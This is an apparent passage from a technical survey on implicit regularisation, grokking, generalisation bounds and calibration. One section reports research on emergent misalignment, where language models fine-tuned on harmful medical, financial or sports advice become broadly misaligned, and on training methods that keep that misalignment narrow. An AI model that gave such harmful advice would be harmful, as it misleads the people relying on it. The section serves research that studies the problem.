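where sinh θ = (e^θ − e^(−θ))/2. Here θ depends on the accumulated gradients, and s starts at 1. Without weight decay, s stays at 1 and the run ends at about (0.81, 2.09). If each weight decays at a rate of α for a time T, s shrinks by a factor of e^(−2αT). A rate of 0.1 for a time of 23 reduces it to 0.01, and nothing restores it after the decay stops. The run then ends at about (0.11, 2.44), close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

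The effect depends on the parameterisation. If the model stores x and y directly and starts from zero, decay keeps (x, y) on the line (c, 2c), so training still ends at (1, 2) once decay is switched off.

Jacobs and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more unknowns than equations. If training converges to an exact fit after weight decay is switched off, that fit minimises a function that depends on the total decay applied earlier, as well as on the starting weights and the parameterisation. The theorem applies only to parameterisations with a special structure, which attention layers generally lack.

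In one experiment, a model trained to recover a sparse matrix from indirect measurements succeeded when weight decay was turned off partway through training, but constant decay prevented an accurate recovery. In another, an image transformer was fine-tuned for 300 epochs, with decay turned off after 150. Its validation accuracy could be more than one percentage point higher than under constant decay, at a similar ratio of nuclear norm to Frobenius norm. Identifying which regulariser determined the final model therefore requires the decay schedule for the whole run.

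### Estimating the regulariser from the remaining gradients

For most networks, nobody can derive the effective regulariser analytically. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose estimating it from the trained weights. They assume that these weights minimise the training loss plus some unknown penalty. The penalty's gradient must then cancel the loss's remaining gradient, so they choose a family of penalties and find the member whose gradient cancels it best.

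For example, if the first run above stops at (0.5, 1), the gradient of the loss there is (−2.5, −5), and the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)(x² + y²) is λ × (0.5, 1). They cancel when λ = 5, so the stopped model is also a ridge solution. One step later, at (0.75, 1.5), the λ needed falls to 1.67. But a run from (2, −1) passes through (2.5, 0), where the loss has the same gradient of (−2.5, −5) and the penalty's gradient is λ × (2.5, 0). No λ cancels the second component, so this penalty is the wrong description of a model stopped there.

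Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on deep networks trained with known squared and absolute-value penalties. It recovered intermediate penalty strengths accurately but was less accurate for very weak and very strong ones. For early stopping in linear regression, it recovered the penalty that Ali and colleagues had derived, once the estimate combined runs on several datasets. For *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, the estimated squared penalty rose with the dropout rate.

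A penalty can reproduce the trained weights without being the true one. The penalty estimated from a single early-stopped run was a simplified one that differed from the theoretical penalty, but retraining with it gave the same weights. The method also has difficulty distinguishing penalties whose gradients point in similar directions.

The method has a further limit when many models fit the data exactly. At (1, 2), the gradient of the loss is zero, so the estimated penalty is also zero, even though gradient descent picked this solution over infinitely many others. A variant compares each training step with the gradient of the loss, but for plain gradient descent the two match by definition. Both versions can detect a regulariser that is traded off against the loss, but they can miss a preference that only breaks ties.

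### Grokking

*Grokking* is a jump in test performance long after a network has fitted its training data. It gives researchers a controlled case in which a memorising solution and a general one both fit the training data. In a standard task, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Training uses only some of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answers every training pair correctly but gets nearly all the other pairs wrong. Much later, its accuracy on those other pairs can rise to 100%.

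#### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the jump in test accuracy to weight decay. They define a circuit as an internal mechanism that computes an answer, and call it efficient if it produces large *logits* (the scores that the network converts into probabilities) with small weights. Once all training answers are correct, larger logits still lower the loss, but weight decay penalises large weights. If the circuit that generalises is more efficient than the one that memorises, training can lower the penalised loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. The jump comes late because the network learns the general circuit more slowly.

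A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so its weight decay penalty rises with the size of the training set, while the general circuit already handles new examples. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. The strength of the weight decay should not change this size, since it multiplies both penalties equally.

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this account and tested them on small transformers:

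- To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels. More examples required larger weights for the same logits. In networks that had learned the general solution, the number of examples made no difference.
- They took networks that had grokked and continued training them on a small subset of the data. Below a certain size, test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero. They call this *ungrokking*.
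- The accuracy after ungrokking depended on the size of the subset but not on the strength of the weight decay.
- Near the critical size, they expected that some networks might end with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs, at least six ended with a late rise to only middling accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but did not strictly imply it.

Ungrokking is strong evidence because the network had already learned the general solution, which still fitted all the remaining data. The theory also held in experiments with AdamW, even though it treats weight decay as a squared penalty, which AdamW does not minimise.

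#### How much weight decay

Later experiments suggest that weight decay mainly controls the speed of grokking, within limits. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) describes networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together. Addition took about 13,000 steps to generalise with a decay of 1.0 and 98,000 with 0.1. Between 0.5 and 0.1, halving the decay roughly doubled the number of steps. No run without decay generalised within the training budget, but the same trend would predict a very long delay for those runs anyway.

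Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. The best value depends on the setup. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports a best decay of 0.001 for a simple network trained with stochastic gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW.

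#### Grokking without weight decay

The 20% of runs that grokked without weight decay are a problem for the efficiency account, which relies on it. Varma and colleagues knew of earlier examples of grokking without weight decay and called their explanation incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent's implicit bias might also favour the general circuit.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why grokking so often fails without weight decay. After a network has memorised its data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its answers. Eventually the correct logit exceeds the others by so much (about 17 in the usual 32-bit arithmetic) that the computed probability rounds to exactly 1. The gradient for the correct answer is then zero, and useful learning stops.

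They tested this explanation by replacing the exponential function that converts logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on several standard tasks while their weights grew substantially, so grokking doesn't require the weight norm to shrink. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly stops the scaling. One network then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

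These results do not show that training on the ordinary loss would reach the general solution without rounding errors, because the slower function changes the loss as well as the rounding, and the modified gradient is itself a regulariser. Higher precision is a cleaner test. It postponed the failure and improved test accuracy at intermediate dataset sizes, but networks trained on the smallest dataset still did not generalise.

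Both accounts may be right. For networks whose output scales with a power of their weights, gradient descent tends to increase the margin relative to the size of the weights. This resembles a preference for efficient circuits, and the process is slow, so rounding errors could stop it early. Weight decay may speed up the process, prevent the rounding errors, or both. Rounding errors alone do not easily explain ungrokking, since they would stop a network from changing rather than return it to memorising.

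A network trained without weight decay may also lose a general solution after reaching it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network grokked without decay and much later lost its test accuracy. With a decay of 0.01, its accuracy remained stable.

#### One algorithm, different circuits

Training also selects among solutions that all generalise. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. Every training method that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, which represents numbers as angles on a circle, though the number of neurons implementing it varied.

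With Adam and a squared penalty, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. Neurons with small gradients shrank towards zero because the penalty dominated their updates. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients to the same size for every neuron, the number rose to 254. The training loss barely changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

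The two kinds of network responded differently to pruning and further training. The concentrated one kept at least 90% accuracy after losing 62% of its neurons, smallest first, compared with 20% for the other. It also learned subtraction in 640 epochs instead of 1,540, largely by using its spare neurons. Results about how a model responds to such changes may therefore not hold for both networks, even if results about what it computes do.

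Weight decay is also not sufficient for grokking. In the study, several training methods that replaced the true gradient with an approximation fitted the training data but still had near-zero test accuracy after 15,000 epochs, despite weight decay. Sager and colleagues propose that the approximate signals maintain weights that decay would otherwise remove. A measure of such weights separated the methods that grokked from those that did not, but did not predict which runs of a given method would grok.

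### Narrow and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small dataset) can also have a narrow and a broad solution. Models fine-tuned on harmful advice in one domain often give harmful answers in others too, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports harmful answer rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated questions after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively.

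In *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, about 60% of its medical answers and 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They also tried mixing in good advice from other domains. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned. When they added enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

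Adding an explicit penalty during fine-tuning worked better. The penalty discouraged the model's outputs on non-medical questions from differing from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two output distributions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty had to be strong, because a model trained with a weaker one could at first seem misaligned only on medical questions, but multiplying its fine-tuned parameters by a larger factor brought the general misalignment back.

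#### Measuring norm and stability

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three setups. One added a single vector to the model's internal activity, and the other two added low-rank matrices to its weights. To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's parameters by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their best loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions'.

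To measure stability, they replaced part of each solution with random noise perpendicular to it. At noise level ε, the new parameters were √(1 − ε²) times the old ones plus ε times the noise. The loss rose more for the narrow solutions at every noise level. When they removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training, the models became broadly misaligned.

This reversion differs from the lasting effect that Jacobs and colleagues found. In their theorem, past weight decay selects among exact fits, so the remaining loss does not push training away from the selected one. Here the broad solution has a lower loss than the narrow one, so training moves towards it once the penalty is gone, and implicit bias cannot be the whole explanation.

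The narrow solutions' higher loss is partly expected, because a model trained with an extra penalty usually fits the original data less well. This higher loss does not prove that every narrow solution fits worse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, but they tried this on only one narrow dataset. Soligo and colleagues obtained narrow models without a KL penalty by training repeatedly on very few examples, but those models gave bad medical advice much less often.

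#### Why the broad solution might fit better

In the discussion of their post, a member of the team suggested that a narrow model must first recognise a question as medical and may sometimes fail. Even rare mistakes can raise the average loss substantially if the model is confident when it makes them. For example, a narrow model that gives the harmful word a probability of 0.9 in nine cases and 0.001 in the tenth has an average loss of 0.79, higher than the 0.69 of a model that always gives it 0.5. A commenter objected that language models recognise medical questions easily, and the team had not yet tested the idea.

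Which solution training picks also depends on the original model. Zhang and colleagues could predict how aligned a fine-tuned model's answers would be from the model's internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. This suggests that pre-training had already made some broad changes easier than others.

The training data could also contribute. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a prompt for subtle misalignment, so the examples may reflect a general instruction to mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length.

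A penalty on the parameters and a penalty on the outputs can favour opposite solutions to the same task. The broad solutions needed smaller parameters, so a stronger weight penalty would probably favour them further. But they also moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original as the narrow solutions did, measured by KL divergence. The narrow models' training ensured this difference on non-medical questions, but it also appeared on medical questions.

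## What a preference for simple models guarantees, and what it cannot

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a low training loss guarantees a low population loss. Most of the results below concern classification, where the loss is the share of examples a model gets wrong.

### Uniform convergence

Suppose the mango shopper writes down a rule before tasting anything, then checks it on 1,000 mangoes. With 95% probability, the rule's error rate on those mangoes will be within 4.3 percentage points of its population error. This guarantee no longer holds if the shopper picks the rule after seeing the data, because the rule with the best score probably scored well partly by luck.

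The guarantee therefore has to cover every rule that training might pick. A model class has *uniform convergence* if, given enough examples, there is a high probability that all its models have training losses within ε of their population losses, whatever the source of the data. For a finite class, ε grows slowly with the number of models. With 1,000 mangoes and 95% confidence, ε is at most 7.3 percentage points for a thousand rules and 9.4 for a million.

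Uniform convergence leads directly to a guarantee for minimising training loss. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the best model in the class has a population loss of 0.12:

1. The best model's training loss is at most 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17.
2. The training-loss minimiser has a training loss no higher than that, so at most 0.17.
3. Its population loss is then at most 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22.

In general, the minimiser is within 2ε of the best model in the class.

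Only the second step depends on how training chose the model, so the argument is easy to adapt to regularised training. A penalised optimum's training loss exceeds that of the best model by at most λ times the best model's penalty, so its population loss is within 2ε plus that amount of the best in the class. If a run instead stops with its training loss slightly above the minimum, that excess replaces the penalty term in the bound.

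The guarantee still holds for regularised training, but it gets weaker as the regulariser gets stronger, even when the regulariser improves the model. To prove a benefit, one has to show that regularised training selects from a smaller set of models, for which ε is smaller.

### VC dimension

Even a weighted sum of two measurements has infinitely many settings, so counting models is not enough. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a class of models by the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

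Rules of the form "good if softness is above t" have VC dimension 1. They can label a single mango either good or bad, but no such rule calls the harder of two mangoes good and the softer one bad.

The shopper can now draw any straight line through the plane of colour and softness and call one side good. For three mangoes that don't lie on one line, the shopper can produce all eight possible labellings by choosing different lines. With four mangoes, at least one labelling is always impossible. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of 3.

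The VC dimension does not always increase with the number of parameters. Sterkenburg's example is the class of sine curves with an adjustable frequency, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

For classification with two labels, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The margin ε is then of order

√((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

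### Structural risk minimisation

A shopper who suspects that no straight line works well might allow polynomial boundaries of any degree. That class has infinite VC dimension, so the guarantee above does not apply.

*Structural risk minimisation* divides such a class into a sequence of smaller ones, here the polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each smaller class gets a weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. The class with weight w has its own margin, of order

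√((VC dimension + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The method picks the model that minimises training loss plus margin, so the margin acts as a penalty. The table uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, δ = 0.05, and a constant of 1 in front of the square root (the real constant is larger).

| Degree | VC dimension | Penalty with 1,000 examples | Examples needed to come within 0.10 of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
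| 1 | 3 | 0.082 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.102 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.123 | 6,000 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.276 | 30,400 |

(Sterkenburg uses VC dimensions of 4 and 5 for linear and quadratic boundaries in a similar example. The correct figures are 3 and 6, but his argument doesn't depend on them.)

If the best models of degrees 1, 2 and 3 have training losses of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.11, their totals with 1,000 examples are 0.232, 0.222 and 0.233. The method picks the quadratic, although the cubic fits the training data better.

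The same three steps show that the selected model is within twice a margin of the best model, but the margin is now that of the first class containing the best model. The shopper doesn't know which class that is, and so can't know in advance how many mangoes to taste. If it is the straight lines, 2,700 are enough, but if it is the polynomials of degree 10, the shopper needs 30,400. After training, the shopper knows which class the selected model came from and can add that class's margin to the training loss to get an upper limit on the population loss.

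### Sterkenburg's argument for simplicity

Sterkenburg uses these results to defend a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. His argument has two premises:

1. For a complex class, one must trade fit for simplicity in order to have two guarantees. One is that the selected model's training loss indicates its population loss, and the other is that the selected model is nearly as good as the best one available.
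2. One should aim to have these guarantees.

It follows that one should trade fit for simplicity. Nothing in the premises says that the truth is simple.

In support of the first premise, Sterkenburg proves that minimising training loss alone cannot give the second guarantee for any class with infinite VC dimension. For any large sample size n, he chooses 2n inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Each label agrees with some reference model two-thirds of the time. Many inputs appear only once in the training data, and about a third of these have the wrong label, which the training-loss minimiser copies. With probability above 1/45, the minimiser's population loss exceeds the reference model's by at least 1/48, no matter how large n is.

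This does not rule out every method that avoids an explicit trade-off. Sterkenburg accepts that the premise is not a theorem and mentions cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, as a possible exception.

The second premise is more controversial, because the guarantees depend on an ordering of classes that somebody has to choose. The theory would also let the shopper put one intricate degree-40 curve in its own class at the start of the sequence, where it would get the smallest penalty. If preferring early classes helps only when they happen to contain good models, the argument seems circular. The philosopher John Norton holds a similar view, that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific facts about the domain.

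Sterkenburg replies that a preference for simple models can be a good strategy even if nobody believes the corresponding claim about the world. Compared with minimising training loss over the largest class, structural risk minimisation gives a much smaller margin if the classes are ordered well and a only slightly larger one if they are ordered badly. For example, with 100 nested classes that have equal weights and VC dimensions from 1 to 100, the margin is 44% smaller if the best model is in the 25th class. It is smaller if the best model is in any of the first 95 classes, and at most 2% larger if it is in one of the last five.

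Sterkenburg recognises that a margin only 2% worse than a useless one is still useless, so he relies on the other guarantee for the unlucky case. If the method selects a model from a late class, or one from an early class with a high training loss, this is a sign that the ordering was poor and that the shopper should revise it. However, the theorem requires the ordering to be fixed before the data are seen, so the shopper would need a fresh sample of mangoes to get the same guarantee for the revised ordering.

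The reply seems right, but it supports less than people usually want from Occam's razor. It justifies having some ordering of models, but cannot show that ordering them by the size of their weights is better than another ordering. If weight penalties work well in practice, that is partly because of the tasks people train on. Sterkenburg makes no claim about dropout or early stopping, and a weight penalty whose λ is tuned on validation data is not the penalty in his theorem.

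### Bounds for large networks

For large networks, the classical bounds are usually *vacuous*. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that a vacuous bound gives only a trivial limit, such as an error of at most some figure above 100%. With a million training examples and a VC dimension of a billion, the square root above is about 32, or 3,200 percentage points.

A large enough network can fit random labels, so the class contains models that make no errors on the training data but do no better than chance on new data. Even with better constants, a bound on the gap between training and test error cannot be small if it must hold for every model in the class. But training may rarely reach the models that fail on new data, because of its implicit bias. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reviews attempts to get useful bounds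 by considering only the parameters that the training algorithm visits.

The tightest bounds for language models take a different approach, based on compression. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing models before seeing the data, and treats each model as a class of its own, with weight 2^(−b) if its description takes b bits. This is structural risk minimisation with the VC dimensions left out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population loss of every model exceeds its training loss by at most

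√((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A network with billions of parameters can have a small margin if its description is short. The bound holds however the model was trained, with or without regularisation.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this approach to models that classify the outputs of other AI systems as safe or unsafe. They kept an existing safety model frozen and trained only a tiny adjustment to it. For one 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the smallest adjustment was one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits. Storing these numbers took 64 bits, and storing a separate scale for each layer took another 512. Sharing one 16-bit scale across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80.

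With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula above gives a margin of 14 percentage points for 576 bits and 5.4 points for 80 bits. Lamb and colleagues used a sharper formula and tested five safety models on four benchmarks. The shared scale gave the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss, and tightness depended more on the complexity of the adjustment than on the size of the frozen model. The guarantee holds only if the frozen model does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. It also covers only new cases from the same source, so it no longer holds if the monitored system or its users' prompts change.

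Describing an entire language model takes far more bits. The best methods for rounding parameters still use up to about 4 bits per parameter, even if training has stored little information in them. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model, trained normally on real data, determines which candidate the student trains on next. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the code only records which one was chosen at each step. This takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree.

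For language models trained with a compute-optimal balance of size and data, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that is one bit for every 20 tokens. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with a billion parameters, and these bounds tighten as models grow. They are tighter than 4-bit rounding would give even if it caused no errors. The bounds apply to the student, not to the normally trained teacher that it closely follows.

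In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) bound the loss of a trained network without compressing or otherwise changing it. Their bound was non-vacuous for every network they evaluated, including image classifiers with 600 million parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the compression approach to language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, encoding only the change from the original model's parameters.

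A held-out test set often gives a much tighter guarantee than a compression bound. For one fixed model and 10,000 fresh examples, the margin is 1.2 points, whatever the model's size. Compression bounds are useful mainly when labelled data are too scarce to hold any out, or when the aim is to explain why a model generalises.

### Can a penalty describe every successful learner?

The guarantees so far support methods that minimise training error plus a penalty. Perhaps every successful learning method is equivalent to one of these, with a suitable penalty. The penalty must be fixed before the data arrive, since otherwise one could assign a penalty of zero to whatever model the method returned.

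A class is *learnable* if some method reaches any desired accuracy, with any desired confidence, from a number of examples that does not depend on the data source. The rest of this section assumes that some model in the class makes no errors. With two labels, minimising training loss without a penalty then learns every learnable class. With unboundedly many labels, this is no longer true. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) shows that a class can be learnable without having uniform convergence.

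In *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014), Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed that for some learnable classes, every successful method must sometimes return a predictor from outside the class. In a version of their example, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and each model in the class corresponds to a set of 500 of them. The model labels every input in its set with the set's name and every other input with a star.

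If a set's name appears in the data, it identifies the true model at once. But suppose all the data come from outside the true set, so every label is a star. After 50 different inputs, a method that must return a model from the class has to pick some set of 500, and on average it will mislabel about 47% of the inputs that occur. Always predicting a star would make no errors, but no model in the class does that. Structural risk minimisation always returns a model from the class, so no penalty can solve this problem when the number of inputs is unlimited.

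#### Local regularisation

*Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning* introduced a more flexible kind of penalty called a *local regulariser*, which gives each model a score that can depend on the input for which a prediction is needed. Among the models that fit all the training data, the method uses the prediction of the one with the lowest score at that input. Different models can supply the predictions for different inputs, so the resulting predictor need not be in the class. The star problem becomes easy because the scores can favour models that output a star at the given input.

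Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked in *Open Problem* whether some local regulariser learns every learnable class. They suspected not, and proposed a candidate counterexample. They already knew that the answer becomes yes if the regulariser's scores may also depend on the training inputs, without their labels.

*Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners* (Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi, 2025) gives a partial answer. In its setting, an adversary chooses the inputs and the true model. The learner sees all the inputs and every label except one, chosen at random, which it must predict.

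The class uses an idea from cryptography. Each model gives every input one of two labels, which are strings of zeros and ones. An input gets the first label if the two strings agree at the position corresponding to that input, and the second if they differ there. The two labels together reveal the whole model, but one label alone reveals almost nothing about which inputs get the other.

Jafar and colleagues then constructed four prediction tasks that share the same test input but have different true models. To get all four right, a local regulariser would have to score model 1 below model 2, model 2 below model 3, model 3 below model 4, and model 4 below model 1. This is impossible, so at least one prediction is wrong, and for every problem size there is a problem with an error of at least 25%. The proof did not extend to ordinary learning from random examples, where a single difficult input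 may rarely occur.

#### Hou's tournaments

*Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) settles the ordinary case by constructing a learnable class that no local regulariser learns.

In Hou's construction, an input is a full table of results for a tournament in which every team plays every other team once, with no draws. Each model outputs the winner of one particular match. The class contains a model for every match in tournaments of every size.

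The class is easy to learn. Once two different winners have appeared in the training labels, the learner can identify the right match. Until then, it predicts the only winner seen so far. It needs at most 74 examples for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, however many teams there are.

To defeat a local regulariser, Hou uses only tables in which the same team, say A, wins the true match, so every training label is A. The data rule out any match that doesn't involve A and any match that A lost in at least one training table. A false match involving A is consistent with n examples only if A won it in all of them, which has probability 2^(−n).

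The regulariser has already ranked all the matches by score, and for a new table it uses the surviving match with the lowest score. Suppose A won the true match in this table but lost a false match that has survived. If the false match ranks first, the prediction is wrong. To rule out this error whichever matches survive, the ranking must put every match that A won ahead of every match that A lost. The same must hold for every team, since any team could take A's place.

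Now suppose that, in the new table, A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A:

| Team | Won | Lost | Ranking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A–B | C–A | A–B ahead of C–A |
| C | C–A | B–C | C–A ahead of B–C |
| B | B–C | A–B | B–C ahead of A–B |

Together, these requirements mean A–B must rank above itself, so no ranking satisfies them all. The scores can depend on the table but not on which team has been appearing in the training labels, and that is the information needed here.

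In a random tournament, a quarter of all groups of three teams form such a cycle. Hou chooses the number of teams for each sample size so that about one false match remains on average. This takes 1,025 teams for 10 examples and about a million for 20. For every sample size, some choice of true match and winning team gives the regulariser an expected error of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%. That is small, but learnability requires the error to approach zero as the sample grows, and here it does not.

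The proof depends on two requirements in the definition of a local regulariser. The regulariser must succeed however ties are broken, since otherwise one could give every model the same score and let the tie-breaking rule choose. Its scores also cannot depend on the sample. Penalties that depend on the inputs can do more. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) showed that when the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, a randomised form of regularisation is optimal among methods that return models from the class. Early stopping in least squares also corresponds to a penalty that depends on the training inputs, so Hou's restriction on the scores would exclude some familiar regularisers.

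These results concern problems with unboundedly many labels, and we can infer little from them about ordinary networks. If the number of teams stays fixed at 1,025, the probability that any false match survives 30 examples is about one in a million, and every local regulariser learns the problem. An image classifier also chooses from a fixed list of labels.

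## Calibration: a result about ideal predictors that survives some penalties

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the mangoes to which it gives a probability of 0.8, for example, 80% should turn out to be good. The best predictor of any kind has this property under both squared and logarithmic loss. If a kind of mango is good with probability q and the model predicts v, the expected squared loss is

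q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = q(1 − q) + (v − q)²,

which is lowest at v = q. The expected logarithmic loss is lowest there too. Statisticians call losses of this type *proper*. The Bayes optimal predictor minimises the expected loss separately for every kind of mango, so it always outputs the true probability.

Calibration matters to people who act on predictions. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe someone who loses 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and 0.1 by carrying one on a dry day. If they know the true probability of rain, their best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1, and if they have only a calibrated forecast, even a crude one, their best rule is to treat the forecast as the true probability. But a calibrated forecast may not be informative, since a forecaster who always predicts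 the average frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated.

### The best model in a class can be miscalibrated

Training chooses a model from a restricted class, and the best model in that class need not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with one input, x, and two equally common outcomes. x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the outcome is 0, and between −1 and 3 when it is 1. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

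With unlimited data, logistic regression gives x a weight of about 1.45. Its predictions rise from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. When the model predicts 0.75, outcome 1 occurs only half the time. The class contains a perfectly calibrated model, which has a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5. But that model's logarithmic loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best model in the class, so minimising the loss selects a miscalibrated model.

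### Local optimality

The miscalibrated model's loss would fall from 0.42 to 0.35, the lowest possible, if every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 were replaced with 0.5, every lower one with 0 and every higher one with 1. Logistic regression cannot produce these adjusted predictions, because its predictions must follow a single S-shaped curve.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs lowers the expected loss, for any loss whose expected value is minimised only by predicting the true probability. They call this condition *local optimality*. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 60% of the time when a model predicts 0.7. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the average squared loss on those cases by 0.1² = 0.01. If outcome 1 instead occurs 70% of the time, no replacement lowers the loss. Because these adjustments depend only on the model's output,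 a locally optimal model can still have a much higher loss than the best predictor of any kind.

Some model classes allow every such adjustment. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of questions and gives each group a prediction, so adjusting its outputs changes only those predictions and not the tree's shape. The best tree of a given shape is therefore calibrated.

Neural networks cannot make arbitrarily abrupt adjustments, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual ones. They allow any adjustment η(v) that changes by no more than the prediction v does. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the *smooth calibration error*, the largest average of

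(outcome − prediction) × η(prediction)

over adjustments of this kind with values between −1 and 1. They prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

For example, if no gradual adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0025, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. A similar result holds for logarithmic loss.

The more common measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. It can jump after a tiny change in the model. Suppose half of all mangoes are good and a model predicts 0.5 for each, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions become 0.501 for the good ones and 0.499 for the bad ones, the expected calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, but the smooth error hardly changes.

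Local optimality can survive a penalty. Suppose a model minimises squared loss + λ × complexity, as in structural risk minimisation. Suppose also that the model class allows every gradual adjustment, and that each adjustment raises complexity by at most 1. Then no adjustment can lower the model's squared loss by more than λ, because the adjusted model would have a lower penalised loss than the minimum. The post-processing gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error at most √λ.

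### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall but not for particular groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection.

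The formal definition uses *auditors*. An auditor c takes an input x and the model's prediction f(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1. The violation that it detects is

β = average of c(x, f(x)) × (outcome − f(x)).

A model is multicalibrated to within γ if |β| is at most γ for every auditor in the collection. For an auditor that returns 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, β is the group's share of the population times the model's average error in that group. If a group makes up 10% of cases and the model underestimates its outcomes by 0.2 on average, β is 0.02.

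The original method repeatedly corrects a trained model until no auditor detects a large violation. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked whether minimising the loss could be enough without these corrections. They consider ReLU networks with n nodes, and auditors that are networks with k nodes. Their proof has four steps.

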